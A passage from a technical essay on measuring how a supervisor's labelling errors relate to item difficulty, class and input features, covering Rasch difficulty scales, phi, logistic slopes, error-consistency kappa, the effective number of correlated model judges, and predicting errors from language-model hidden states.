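If a difficulty scale includes the supervisor's own answers, the supervisor's errors will correlate with difficulty even when they are random. Suppose R and four other labellers each make random, independent errors on 20% of items, and an item's difficulty is the share of the five who get it wrong. R's errors then correlate with difficulty at $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, because each error raises the difficulty score of the item it occurs on. That is higher than H's correlation of 0.40. If the scale uses only the other four labellers, R's correlation is 0.

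A large pool of other labellers gives a finer scale. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took the published answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. They fitted the Rasch model from educational testing, in which labeller $j$ gets item $i$ right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

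Here $\theta_j$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the labeller has an even chance of answering correctly. If every labeller answers every item, the Rasch model ranks items in the same order as their share of wrong answers. The model is more useful when labellers answer different items, because it accounts for some labellers getting harder items than others.

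Kordi and colleagues then tested models from outside the pool and found that these models' accuracy fell as the estimated difficulty rose, which rules out circularity. But the difficulty scale matched human-based measures poorly. Its correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another.

When other labellers are scarce, the experimenter can train several copies of a model supervisor on different samples of data, use some copies to build the difficulty scale, and measure the errors of another. Asking one trained model the same questions twice, once to build the scale and once to measure errors, doesn't work. The model will mostly repeat its errors, so they will seem to be concentrated on hard items. Separate copies only show what is hard for that kind of model, so a scale built from them is a poor way to compare the model with a person.

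### Error rates and coefficients

The basic result is the error rate in each difficulty band. The coefficient φ summarizes these rates in one number, which is 0.40 for H and 0 for R, C and L. If the difficulty scale has more than two levels, Spearman's rank correlation (the ordinary correlation applied to ranks) can replace φ.

Logistic regression offers another summary. It models the probability $p$ of an error at difficulty $d$ as

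$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bd$$

The slope $b$ is the change in the log odds of an error for each unit of difficulty $d$, which is 0 for easy items and 1 for hard ones. H's error rates are 4% on easy items and 36% on hard ones, so its odds of an error are 0.04/0.96 and 0.36/0.64. The second is 13.5 times the first, so $b$ is ln 13.5, or about 2.6, with a 95% interval from about 2.3 to 2.9. The other three supervisors have a slope of 0.

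With two bands, the slope depends only on the two error rates, but φ also depends on the share of items that are hard. If nine in ten items were hard and H's error rate in each band stayed the same, φ would fall to 0.20 and the slope would not change. The slope is therefore better for comparing datasets that share a difficulty scale.

### One coefficient can hide the shape of the curve

Suppose two more supervisors, G and J, label 2,000 yes/no items in four difficulty bands of 500. Both make 400 errors. G's errors rise gradually, and J's jump in the last band:

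| Supervisor | Band 1 (easiest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.2% | 13.4% | 26.6% | 39.8% |
| J | 9% | 9% | 9% | 53% |

G and J both have a correlation of 0.37 between errors and band number, and a logistic slope of about 0.98. The slopes are identical because the regression uses only the total number of errors and their average difficulty, which are the same for both. But J is wrong more often than right in the hardest band, so the idealised student from the previous section, which learns the most common label in every group it can distinguish, would score 100% when trained on G and 75% when trained on J.

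Real curves differ in shape too. These are error rates from van Noord and Voors, with the puzzles grouped by how many of the three people solved them:

| Model | All three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 4.7% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2% | 58.5% | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 74.3% | 93.1% | 87.9% | 90.7% |

Each group has only 43 to 57 puzzles, so small differences mean little. Still, the strongest model's errors rise mainly at the hard end, and the weakest model does noticeably better only at the easy end. The Rasch formula predicts this pattern because its curve is steepest where an item's difficulty is close to the labeller's ability, and flat far above or below it. Two supervisors can therefore have different curves only because one is more accurate, which is another reason to match their accuracies first.

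### Class can mask or mimic a difficulty effect

In the invented table, half of the easy items and half of the hard ones are truly "yes". Suppose instead that 80% of the hard items and 20% of the easy ones are truly "no". C, which mostly errs on true "no" items, would be wrong on 29.6% of hard items and 10.4% of easy ones. The φ between its errors and difficulty would be 0.24, even though within each class its error rate is the same on easy and hard items.

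Class can also hide a real effect. Here is a supervisor that errs more on "no" items and more on hard ones, on a dataset where most hard items are truly "yes":

| True label | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 4% of 200 | 16% of 800 |
| no | 24% of 800 | 36% of 200 |
| All items | 20% of 1,000 | 20% of 1,000 |

Within each true class, the error rate is 12 points higher on hard items than on easy ones. With the classes combined, the error rate is 20% for both easy and hard items, so φ is 0. Comparing easy and hard items within each true class reveals the effect, as does adding the true class to the logistic regression.

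Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FriendBench*, found class masking a link in real data. People and language models judged from 20 seconds of conversation whether two speakers already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs did. When the judges had only a transcript, the accuracy of people and models on each pair correlated at just 0.20. Within each true class, the average correlation was far higher:

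| What the judges received | All pairs | Within true class |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Audio | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Video with sound | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The cause was a difference in bias. With transcripts, most models strongly favoured the answer "strangers", so they did well on strangers and badly on acquaintances. People slightly favoured "acquaintances". Human and model accuracy therefore moved in opposite directions across the two classes, which hid the agreement between people and models about individual pairs, even though the classes were balanced.

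The transcript result needs careful interpretation because individual people were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A "hard" transcript here is often one that misled people, and the correlation of 0.61 suggests that the same transcripts misled the models.

### Clean labels on easy items may not help with hard ones

When a supervisor's errors fall mostly on hard items, its labels on easy items are nearly clean. But the student has the most to gain on the hard items, where H makes 90% of its errors. If a gold-trained student would get everything right, a student that corrected all of H's errors on easy items and none on hard ones would have a PGR of only 0.10.

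H's labels on hard items contain some signal, since 64% of them are right. By the $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ rule from the previous section, a student needs about 11 times as many labels there as on easy items to determine the answer with the same confidence. A different supervisor could also reach 80% accuracy by labelling 60% of the items perfectly and guessing on the hard 40%. Collecting more of its labels on the hard items would not help, so the student would have to rely on what it learned from the easy ones or had learned before.

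People may come close to this when they supervise models on specialist work. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates of up to 40% on sufficiently specialised questions among physicists who have a PhD or are studying for one.

Burns and colleagues tested in 2023 whether training on easy items alone improves performance on hard ones. They used gold labels throughout, so these experiments isolate the effect of leaving out hard items and don't show what wrong labels on them would do. They defined difficulty in three ways:

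1. **Chess ratings.** They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.
2. **The smallest model that solves the item.** They varied the difficulty cutoff but kept the number of training examples the same. Including harder items generally raised test accuracy, although large models often did well after training only on easy ones. Small models got worse when the items became too hard for them to fit.
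3. **GPT-4's judgments.** GPT-4 compared pairs of questions and picked the easier one, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores. In preliminary results, students that trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of items did well on the rest. But the scores matched other measures of difficulty poorly on some language tasks, so some of the "easy" items may have been hard.

Later results also conflict. Hase and colleagues used four question-answering datasets and found that training on easy questions usually improved performance on hard ones by 70% to 100% as much as training on hard questions did. They also found that easy data can be better when hard data has more label errors. Kordi and colleagues split each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time, and found that the models improved most on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were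 far apart, training sometimes made models perform worse than before.

Part of this conflict comes from how the two groups measured success. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training. On one dataset, training barely helped at any difficulty level, so there was little benefit to carry over. Hase and colleagues used only two or three difficulty levels, mostly on human-based scales, so their "hard" questions may have included many that are easy for models. They too saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the difficulty gap is large enough.

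Whether learning carries over to harder problems may also depend on the task the model learns. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), models saw solutions to competition maths problems from only the easiest three of five difficulty levels. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, models trained to solve the easy problems did not necessarily get better at harder ones, but models trained to judge solutions could.

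There are at least two explanations for why easy labels help. Hase and colleagues suggest that they draw out knowledge the student already has from its earlier training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes the benefit to items that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these items correctly, and the student learns the hard pattern from them, then applies it to items that lack the easy one. If this second mechanism is the main one, a supervisor could label every easy item correctly and still teach the student nothing about the hard items, because the easy items might all lack the pattern that the hard ones require.

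## Measure whether supervisors make the same errors

Two supervisors like H make most of their errors on hard items, so they will often be wrong on the same ones. A second supervisor's labels can correct the first's errors only on items the second gets right, so they add little if the two make the same errors.

A supervisor can repeat all of its errors when asked about the same items again, even if no other supervisor errs on those items, so it helps to consider repeated errors and shared errors separately.

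### Asking the same supervisor again

R makes 400 errors at random, but the table of items doesn't show whether R would make the same errors again. If R's errors are independent each time it labels an item, taking the majority of three answers per item cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, but if R always gives the same answer to the same item, the error rate stays at 20%. The experimenter can find out which is true by having the supervisor label the same items twice and comparing the two columns of *e*.

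How consistently a model gives the same answer on repeated runs varies a lot between tasks. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), one model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). Labels from two different models had an alpha of 0.80. But when Qwen 3 judged chatbot answers in *Rating Roulette* (2025), it gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

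People don't always repeat their own judgments either. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators re-rated some of the images after five months. Their old and new ratings correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 between different annotators.

A supervisor that repeats its answer may still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest of these models gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, even though the students wrote their own prompts.

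Repeating a judgment removes only the part of the error that changes from one attempt to the next. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays several times. One or two calls per essay were enough for a reproducible score, but the models differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. More calls would make each model's average more precise without bringing it closer to the right score.

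### From raw agreement to error consistency

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two supervisors are both right or both wrong, mostly reflects their accuracy. Two supervisors like R, each 80% accurate and whose errors are independent, are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so their raw agreement is 68%. If each were 95% accurate, it would be 90.5%, even though their errors would still be independent.

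Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a correction, so that they could compare people with image classifiers. If two supervisors have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and err independently, their expected overlap is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The observed overlap, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. The difference between the two is the overlap beyond chance. Since $c_{\text{obs}}$ cannot exceed 1, the most this difference could be is $1-c_{\text{exp}}$. Dividing one by the other gives

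$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether answers are right or wrong instead of to the answers themselves. It is 0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones, and negative if the supervisors err together less often than they would by chance.

Suppose now that there are two supervisors of each invented type, and that they err independently within each group of items. Two H supervisors, for example, both have a 36% error rate on hard items, but an error by one on a particular hard item does not make an error by the other more likely. These are the results for the 2,000 items:

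| Pair | Items both get wrong | Observed overlap | Expected overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two R | 80 | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Two H | 131 | 73.1% | 68% | 0.16 |
| Two L | 320 | 92% | 68% | 0.75 |
| One H, one L | 80 | 68% | 68% | 0 |

For two H supervisors, the overlap is 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% on easy items and 0.64² + 0.36² = 53.9% on hard ones, which averages 73.1%. That is 5.1 points above chance, out of a possible 32, so κ is 0.16. For two L supervisors, the overlap is 100% on short prompts, where neither makes errors, and 68% on long ones.

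The κ of 0.16 between the two H supervisors vanishes when we compare them within difficulty bands. On easy items, two independent supervisors with 96% accuracy should overlap on 92.3%, which is what we observe. On hard items, the expected and observed overlap are both 53.9%, so κ is 0 in both bands. For two L supervisors, splitting by difficulty leaves κ at 0.75, and only splitting by prompt length removes it.

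These values match the share of error variance explained by difficulty for H and by prompt length for L. When equally accurate supervisors share a pattern and are otherwise independent, κ equals the share of variance that the pattern explains. If κ stays well above 0 within difficulty bands, either the supervisors share a pattern other than difficulty or the scale doesn't measure difficulty well for them.

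When a question has more than two possible answers, two supervisors can give different wrong answers, and κ ignores whether their wrong answers match. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question about an image wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% by chance. CAPA, a variant of κ for comparing supervisors with students, also accounts for which answer each one gives.

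### Kappa as the probability of copying

Klein and colleagues interpret κ more intuitively, as the probability that one supervisor copies the other's outcome, right or wrong. They prove that κ equals this probability if the copying supervisor otherwise errs independently at the same overall rate. Two H supervisors share errors as much as if one copied the other on 16% of items, though neither has seen the other's answers.

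This reading needs an adjustment when the supervisors' accuracies differ. If one supervisor errs on 10% of items and the other on 30%, κ cannot exceed 0.41, because they must disagree on at least a fifth of the items. A κ of 0.20 would then mean a copying probability of 0.38 if the less accurate supervisor copies the more accurate one, and 0.16 if the more accurate one copies the less accurate one. If one supervisor is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other does. κ can reach 1 only if the accuracies are equal, and −1 only if both supervisors are right exactly half the time. If both are 80% accurate, κ cannot fall below −0.25.

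Klein and colleagues also recommend comparing errors on at least 1,000 items. With 400 items and a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference that an earlier benchmark had reported between people and machines. They recommend an accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%, because a nearly perfect labeller makes too few errors to compare. For the two H supervisors, the interval around 0.16 runs from about 0.11 to 0.21 with all 2,000 items, and from about 0.05 to 0.27 with 400.

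### How consistent people are with each other

A κ between a person and a model is hard to judge without knowing how consistent people are with one another. Geirhos and colleagues measured both on images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The average κ was 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. Networks were far more consistent with one another, and two with quite different designs reached a κ of 0.79 on line drawings.

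Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks probably use different strategies, but unequal accuracy weakens part of this evidence. On the images with conflicting textures, people identified the shape about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. At those accuracies κ cannot exceed about 0.12, so the measured 0.07 is more than half of the maximum. The difference between people and networks also appeared on ordinary photographs, but both were about 96% accurate on those, so there were few errors to compare.

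Newer models match people more closely. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects that ten people had also tried to identify. The average κ between two people was 0.49, a ceiling for what to expect of a model. Individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so comparing a model with a single person could give a very different result.

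Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four matched the human ceiling. The best of these had a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 with the group, slightly above the average pair of people but below the most typical person, whose κ with the other nine was 0.62. The models' accuracy and κ had a rank correlation of only 0.38.

Athreya and Malladi also derive a formula that connects κ with difficulty. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model is right on item $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be the share of people who get that item right. Then

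$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(m,p)}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the model tends to be right on items that more people get right. Comparing a model with a group of people by κ is therefore the same as asking whether the model finds hard what people find hard. In the invented data, a large group of H supervisors would get 96% on each easy item and 64% on each hard one. The covariance between another H's correct answers and these figures is 0.0256, and 2 × 0.0256 / 0.32 is again 0.16.

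This also limits what κ can show. An error that only one person in the group makes affects $p_i$ only through that person's one vote, so a model could match the group's pattern and still be a poor substitute for any one member.

### The effective number of supervisors

For a panel of more than two supervisors, one can combine the pairwise overlaps into a single number. If $k$ supervisors have the same error rate, the average of their error indicators on an item has variance

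$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one supervisor's *e* and $\bar{\varphi}$ is the mean φ over all pairs. Independent supervisors have a φ of 0, so the average of $n$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of supervisors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

When two supervisors have equal accuracy, φ and κ are the same, so the values in the table of pairs apply directly. These are the results for panels of nine:

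| Nine supervisors of type | Mean φ | Effective number | Limit for a very large panel | Accuracy of nine by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 9 | none | 98.0% |
| H | 0.16 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90.5% |
| L | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 75.5% |

The effective number measures how precise the panel's average is, but it does not predict how accurate the panel's majority vote will be. As with a student, the vote's accuracy depends on whether the error rate on some items exceeds one half. A very large panel of H supervisors would therefore get nearly every item right, even though its effective number never exceeds 6.3. A panel of L supervisors becomes less accurate as it grows, falling from 80% for a single L toward 75%.

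An average over pairs can also hide a group that errs together. Suppose three of five supervisors make the same 400 errors, and the other two make identical errors on 400 other items. The effective number is 2.5, but the three always outvote the two, so the panel's accuracy is 80%, the same as each supervisor's.

### Nine model judges that count as two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured whether language models make the same errors. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 items from MNLI, which, like SNLI, is a dataset for classifying how two sentences are related. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and the gold label was the one most of them chose. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

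The mean φ between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label. They were unanimous on 319 items, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time.

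Kohli then estimated how much harm the shared errors did by simulating judges that voted independently but kept their own error rates for each true label and difficulty level. Kohli also repeated the study on two other datasets, SNLI itself and AlphaNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two explanations fits better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
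| Effective number, ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Majority vote of the models | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the panel was 22 points less accurate than it would have been if the judges had made independent errors. Very little of this shortfall came from all the judges finding the same items hard. When Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, differences in difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall. With ten levels, they explained 13.5%.

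Another test shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which is like comparing the two H supervisors within bands. Difficulty alone would have produced a mean φ of 0.06 instead of 0.39. This rules out human disagreement as the main cause, but some items could still be difficult in a way that affects only models.

The human figures correspond to a mean φ of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models, which suggests that people share fewer errors. But the method favours people, because the same annotators set the gold labels. If most of them made the same mistake on an item, that mistake counted as the correct answer. The ten labels per item also came from the pooled answers of all 100 annotators, so the figures describe an average group rather than any particular ten people.

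More complex ways of combining the votes did not help much. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's confusion matrix from the votes alone, and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on gold labels. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene reached 70.7%, below a simple majority, and the weighted vote reached 72.2%. Across all the datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Weights that accounted for the correlations closed 21% on one dataset and lowered accuracy on another.

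Choosing one good judge worked better on SNLI and AlphaNLI, but that also requires gold labels. Prompt wording made little difference to the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

### More accurate judges can share more errors

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the measurement with other models. The judges picked the better of two chatbot responses on RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferred answers. Five small open models, each with two prompts, made ten judges. Their mean φ was 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their mean φ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

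Sharing a developer explains only part of this overlap. Hossain and colleagues found a φ of 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a larger difference, with a mean φ of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges, which included different prompts for the same model, were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges.

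Even two copies of one model can make fairly different errors. Hossain and colleagues trained a small Qwen model twice with different random seeds, and the two copies' errors correlated at only 0.36 to 0.39. Researchers who study a small model as a supervisor should therefore train several copies before attributing its errors to that kind of model.

The φ between frontier and open models was just 0.07. Adding the five open models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three most accurate models alone reached 93.3%, so the panel with more independent errors was not the most accurate.

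Hossain and colleagues also adjusted the frontier models' correlations for item difficulty, and the correlations barely changed. But they measured difficulty by how well the open models performed. Because open and frontier models share so few errors, this measure could not have explained much of what the frontier models have in common.

### Wrong gold labels look like shared errors

When a gold label is wrong, every supervisor who answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. The effect is strongest for accurate supervisors. If two judges each answer 95% of yes/no items correctly and err independently, but 3.3% of the gold labels are wrong, their measured accuracy will be 92% and κ will be 0.35 instead of 0. For two R supervisors, the same gold labels would raise κ only to 0.07.

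Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges also had a measured accuracy of 92%, so a few wrong labels could account for a good part of their φ of 0.56. The researchers checked for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random for the open models, whose φ rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those models were right only about 63% of the time, so wrong labels would have little effect on their φ. Kohli's results have a similar weakness. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, where the gold label is least certain.

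Telling the two explanations apart requires re-examining the items. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* uses agreement between models to find suspicious gold labels. On 134 of 1,500 questions, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the gold label. The audit treats these labels only as candidates for correction, because models often choose the same wrong answer.

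### Errors that everyone shares

Without gold labels, one can measure only whether supervisors agree, and agreement looks the same whether they are all right or all wrong. A second L supervisor therefore can't expose the first one's errors. On long prompts, the two give the same answer on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, as often as two R supervisors do, because swapping the rates of right and wrong answers on yes/no items leaves agreement unchanged. Methods such as Dawid–Skene usually decide which answers are right by assuming that most supervisors are right more often than not, which is false for L on long prompts.

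Adding supervisors doesn't help catch errors that they all make. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of models on 198 science problems. The panel appeared to be unanimously wrong on six, and closer inspection confirmed four of these as real errors. In each case the models had relied on the same convention or assumption, so no check based on disagreement could have flagged the answer. On one chemistry problem, for example, they all reported the enthalpy of formation per mole.

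Gold labels can reveal the errors that supervisors share only if the labels come from a source that doesn't make the same errors. Kohli avoided the newer version of RewardBench because some of its gold labels come from agreement between language models, which could hide errors that the judges share with those models. Gold labels from a human majority likewise hide the errors that most people make. Finding those errors requires a check that doesn't depend on people's opinions, such as running a program or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

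## Measure how well errors can be predicted from the input

Developers usually have gold labels for only some of their items. If the supervisor's errors on those items follow a pattern, a second model can learn the pattern and estimate where the supervisor will be wrong on the rest. Error predictability is how well a model using stated features predicts the supervisor's errors on new items.

Grouping items by class, length or difficulty tests one feature at a time, and only features that someone thought to record. A trained predictor can combine thousands of features.

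### Training and scoring a predictor

The basic procedure is cross-validation:

1. Split the table of items into five parts, keeping items that share a passage together.
2. Train a model on four of the parts to predict the error indicator *e* from the chosen features. Logistic regression is a common choice.
3. Use the model to estimate the probability of an error for every item in the fifth part.
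4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test part, then compare all the estimates with *e*.

Any adjustable settings in the predictor should be chosen using only the training parts. Picking the settings that do best on the test part inflates the score.

For the invented supervisors, a single flag can serve as the predictor. All of L's errors are on long prompts, but so are 100 of its 1,600 correct labels (6.25%). A wrong item therefore outranks a right one with probability 0.9375 and otherwise ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.97.

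Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors. It should be compared with the base error rate, which is 20% here, because flagging items at random would give the same precision.

The third score is the number of bits of uncertainty that the predictor removes. If a share $p$ of items are errors, the uncertainty about a single item is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. At an error rate of 20%, $h$ is 0.72 bits. If a prompt is short, there is no uncertainty about whether L is wrong. On long prompts L is wrong 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits. Only a quarter of prompts are long, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.18 bits, and the length flag removes 0.54. For H, 0.24 bits remain on easy items and 0.94 on hard ones, so the difficulty flag removes only 0.13.

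| Supervisor | Flagged items | AUROC | Error rate among flagged items | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Long prompts | 0.97 | 80% | 0.54 |
| H | Hard items | 0.75 | 36% | 0.13 |
| C | True answer "no" | 0.75 | 36% | 0.13 |
| R | Any | 0.50 | 20% | 0 |

A real predictor gives each item its own probability. Its score in bits is 0.72 minus the average, over the test items, of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An overconfident predictor can get a negative score even with a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the items are ranked.

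*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026) reports this kind of disagreement in predicting the errors of an object-detection model for images. Adding the model's internal features improved error detection in 15 of 16 conditions, measured by a precision-based score that corrects for how common each error type is. But it improved the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to the score in bits, in only 5 of the 16.

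### From prompt length to hidden states

The simplest features are surface properties such as length. Richer features include word counts and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture some of a text's meaning. If the supervisor is a model, the features can also include its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing the text.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted whether a four-billion-parameter Qwen model would solve each of 444 programming tasks. The predictions used the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, a list of 2,560 numbers, before it had written any code. A logistic regression on a compressed version of these numbers had an average AUROC of 0.88 over 50 random splits, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. When Di Cicco subtracted the part of each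 number that length could linearly explain, the AUROC fell only to 0.84. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and there was no similar adjustment for difficulty, so the predictions may mostly reflect how hard a task is.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared several kinds of feature on the same items. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Model and task | Prompt length | Word frequencies | Hidden states |
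|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning, maths | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

On code, word frequencies predicted errors about as well as hidden states did, so a high score from hidden states doesn't show that they contain special information about the model's weaknesses. The last row is less reliable than the others because it averages three datasets, and on one of them GPT-OSS got only two of 30 problems wrong.

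Length, word frequencies and embeddings depend only on the input. For a given model, the hidden states at the end of the prompt also depend only on the input, because the model has not yet answered. A student reads the same input, so it could in principle learn any pattern in these features, though it would have to learn on its own what the supervisor's hidden states represent. Hidden states after the answer also depend on the answer, which may vary between runs.

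Including the supervisor's answer among the features changes what the score measures. R's errors can't be predicted from the input, but a predictor that could solve the task would find all of them by comparing R's answers with its own. Its high score would reflect its ability to solve the task, not a pattern in R's errors. The supervisor's answer should therefore be left out when measuring error structure, though including it is useful for cleaning a dataset. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, predicted a small language model's errors on chess puzzles from the model's hidden state, with an AUROC of 0.74 at the end of the prompt and 0.96 at the end of its answer.

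Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own errors better than other models do. They used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. From the question alone, Llama 3 70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen 2.5 72B predicted whether Llama would with 78.2% accuracy. They concluded that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done just as well. These accuracies therefore don't show that either model could tell which questions Llama would get wrong. AUROC is more informative here, because a constant prediction scores 0.5.

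When the supervisor is a person, records of their behaviour can take the place of hidden states in predicting errors. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) predicts the errors of people who rated search results for music, apps and videos. Its features include the annotator's past performance and experience, the task, and how the annotator completed it.

A model's hidden states can also help predict what people find hard. On competition maths problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The human difficulty scores may be easier to predict partly because they summarize many students' results, while the success rates came from 5 to 50 attempts by one model.

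### Why a low score is inconclusive

A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a supervisor's errors are random like R's. As with grouping, the right feature may be missing. The predictor may also be the wrong kind of model, or a badly trained one. Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.91 with a linear predictor and 0.56 with a small neural network, both using the same hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. For the 7B version, the two predictors scored 0.90 and 0.89, so the network probably failed to train properly on the 3B version.

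Too little data can have the same effect. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments, the AUROC rose from 0.76 with 100 training examples to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Sampling error aside, the number of bits a predictor removes is only a lower bound on how much its features reveal about the errors.

### Three controls

Shuffling *e* among the items, then training and scoring the predictor again in the same way, tests the procedure itself. With 400 errors among 2,000 items, the AUROC should usually fall between about 0.47 and 0.53. Higher scores suggest a mistake, such as choosing settings on the test items. This check won't detect near-duplicate items, because shuffling gives the copies unrelated values of *e*.

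The next control is a predictor that is given only the true class. A predictor that uses the text could score 0.75 on C just by identifying items whose answer is "no", and the class-only baseline would score 0.75 too. A score above this baseline shows that errors also vary between items of the same class.

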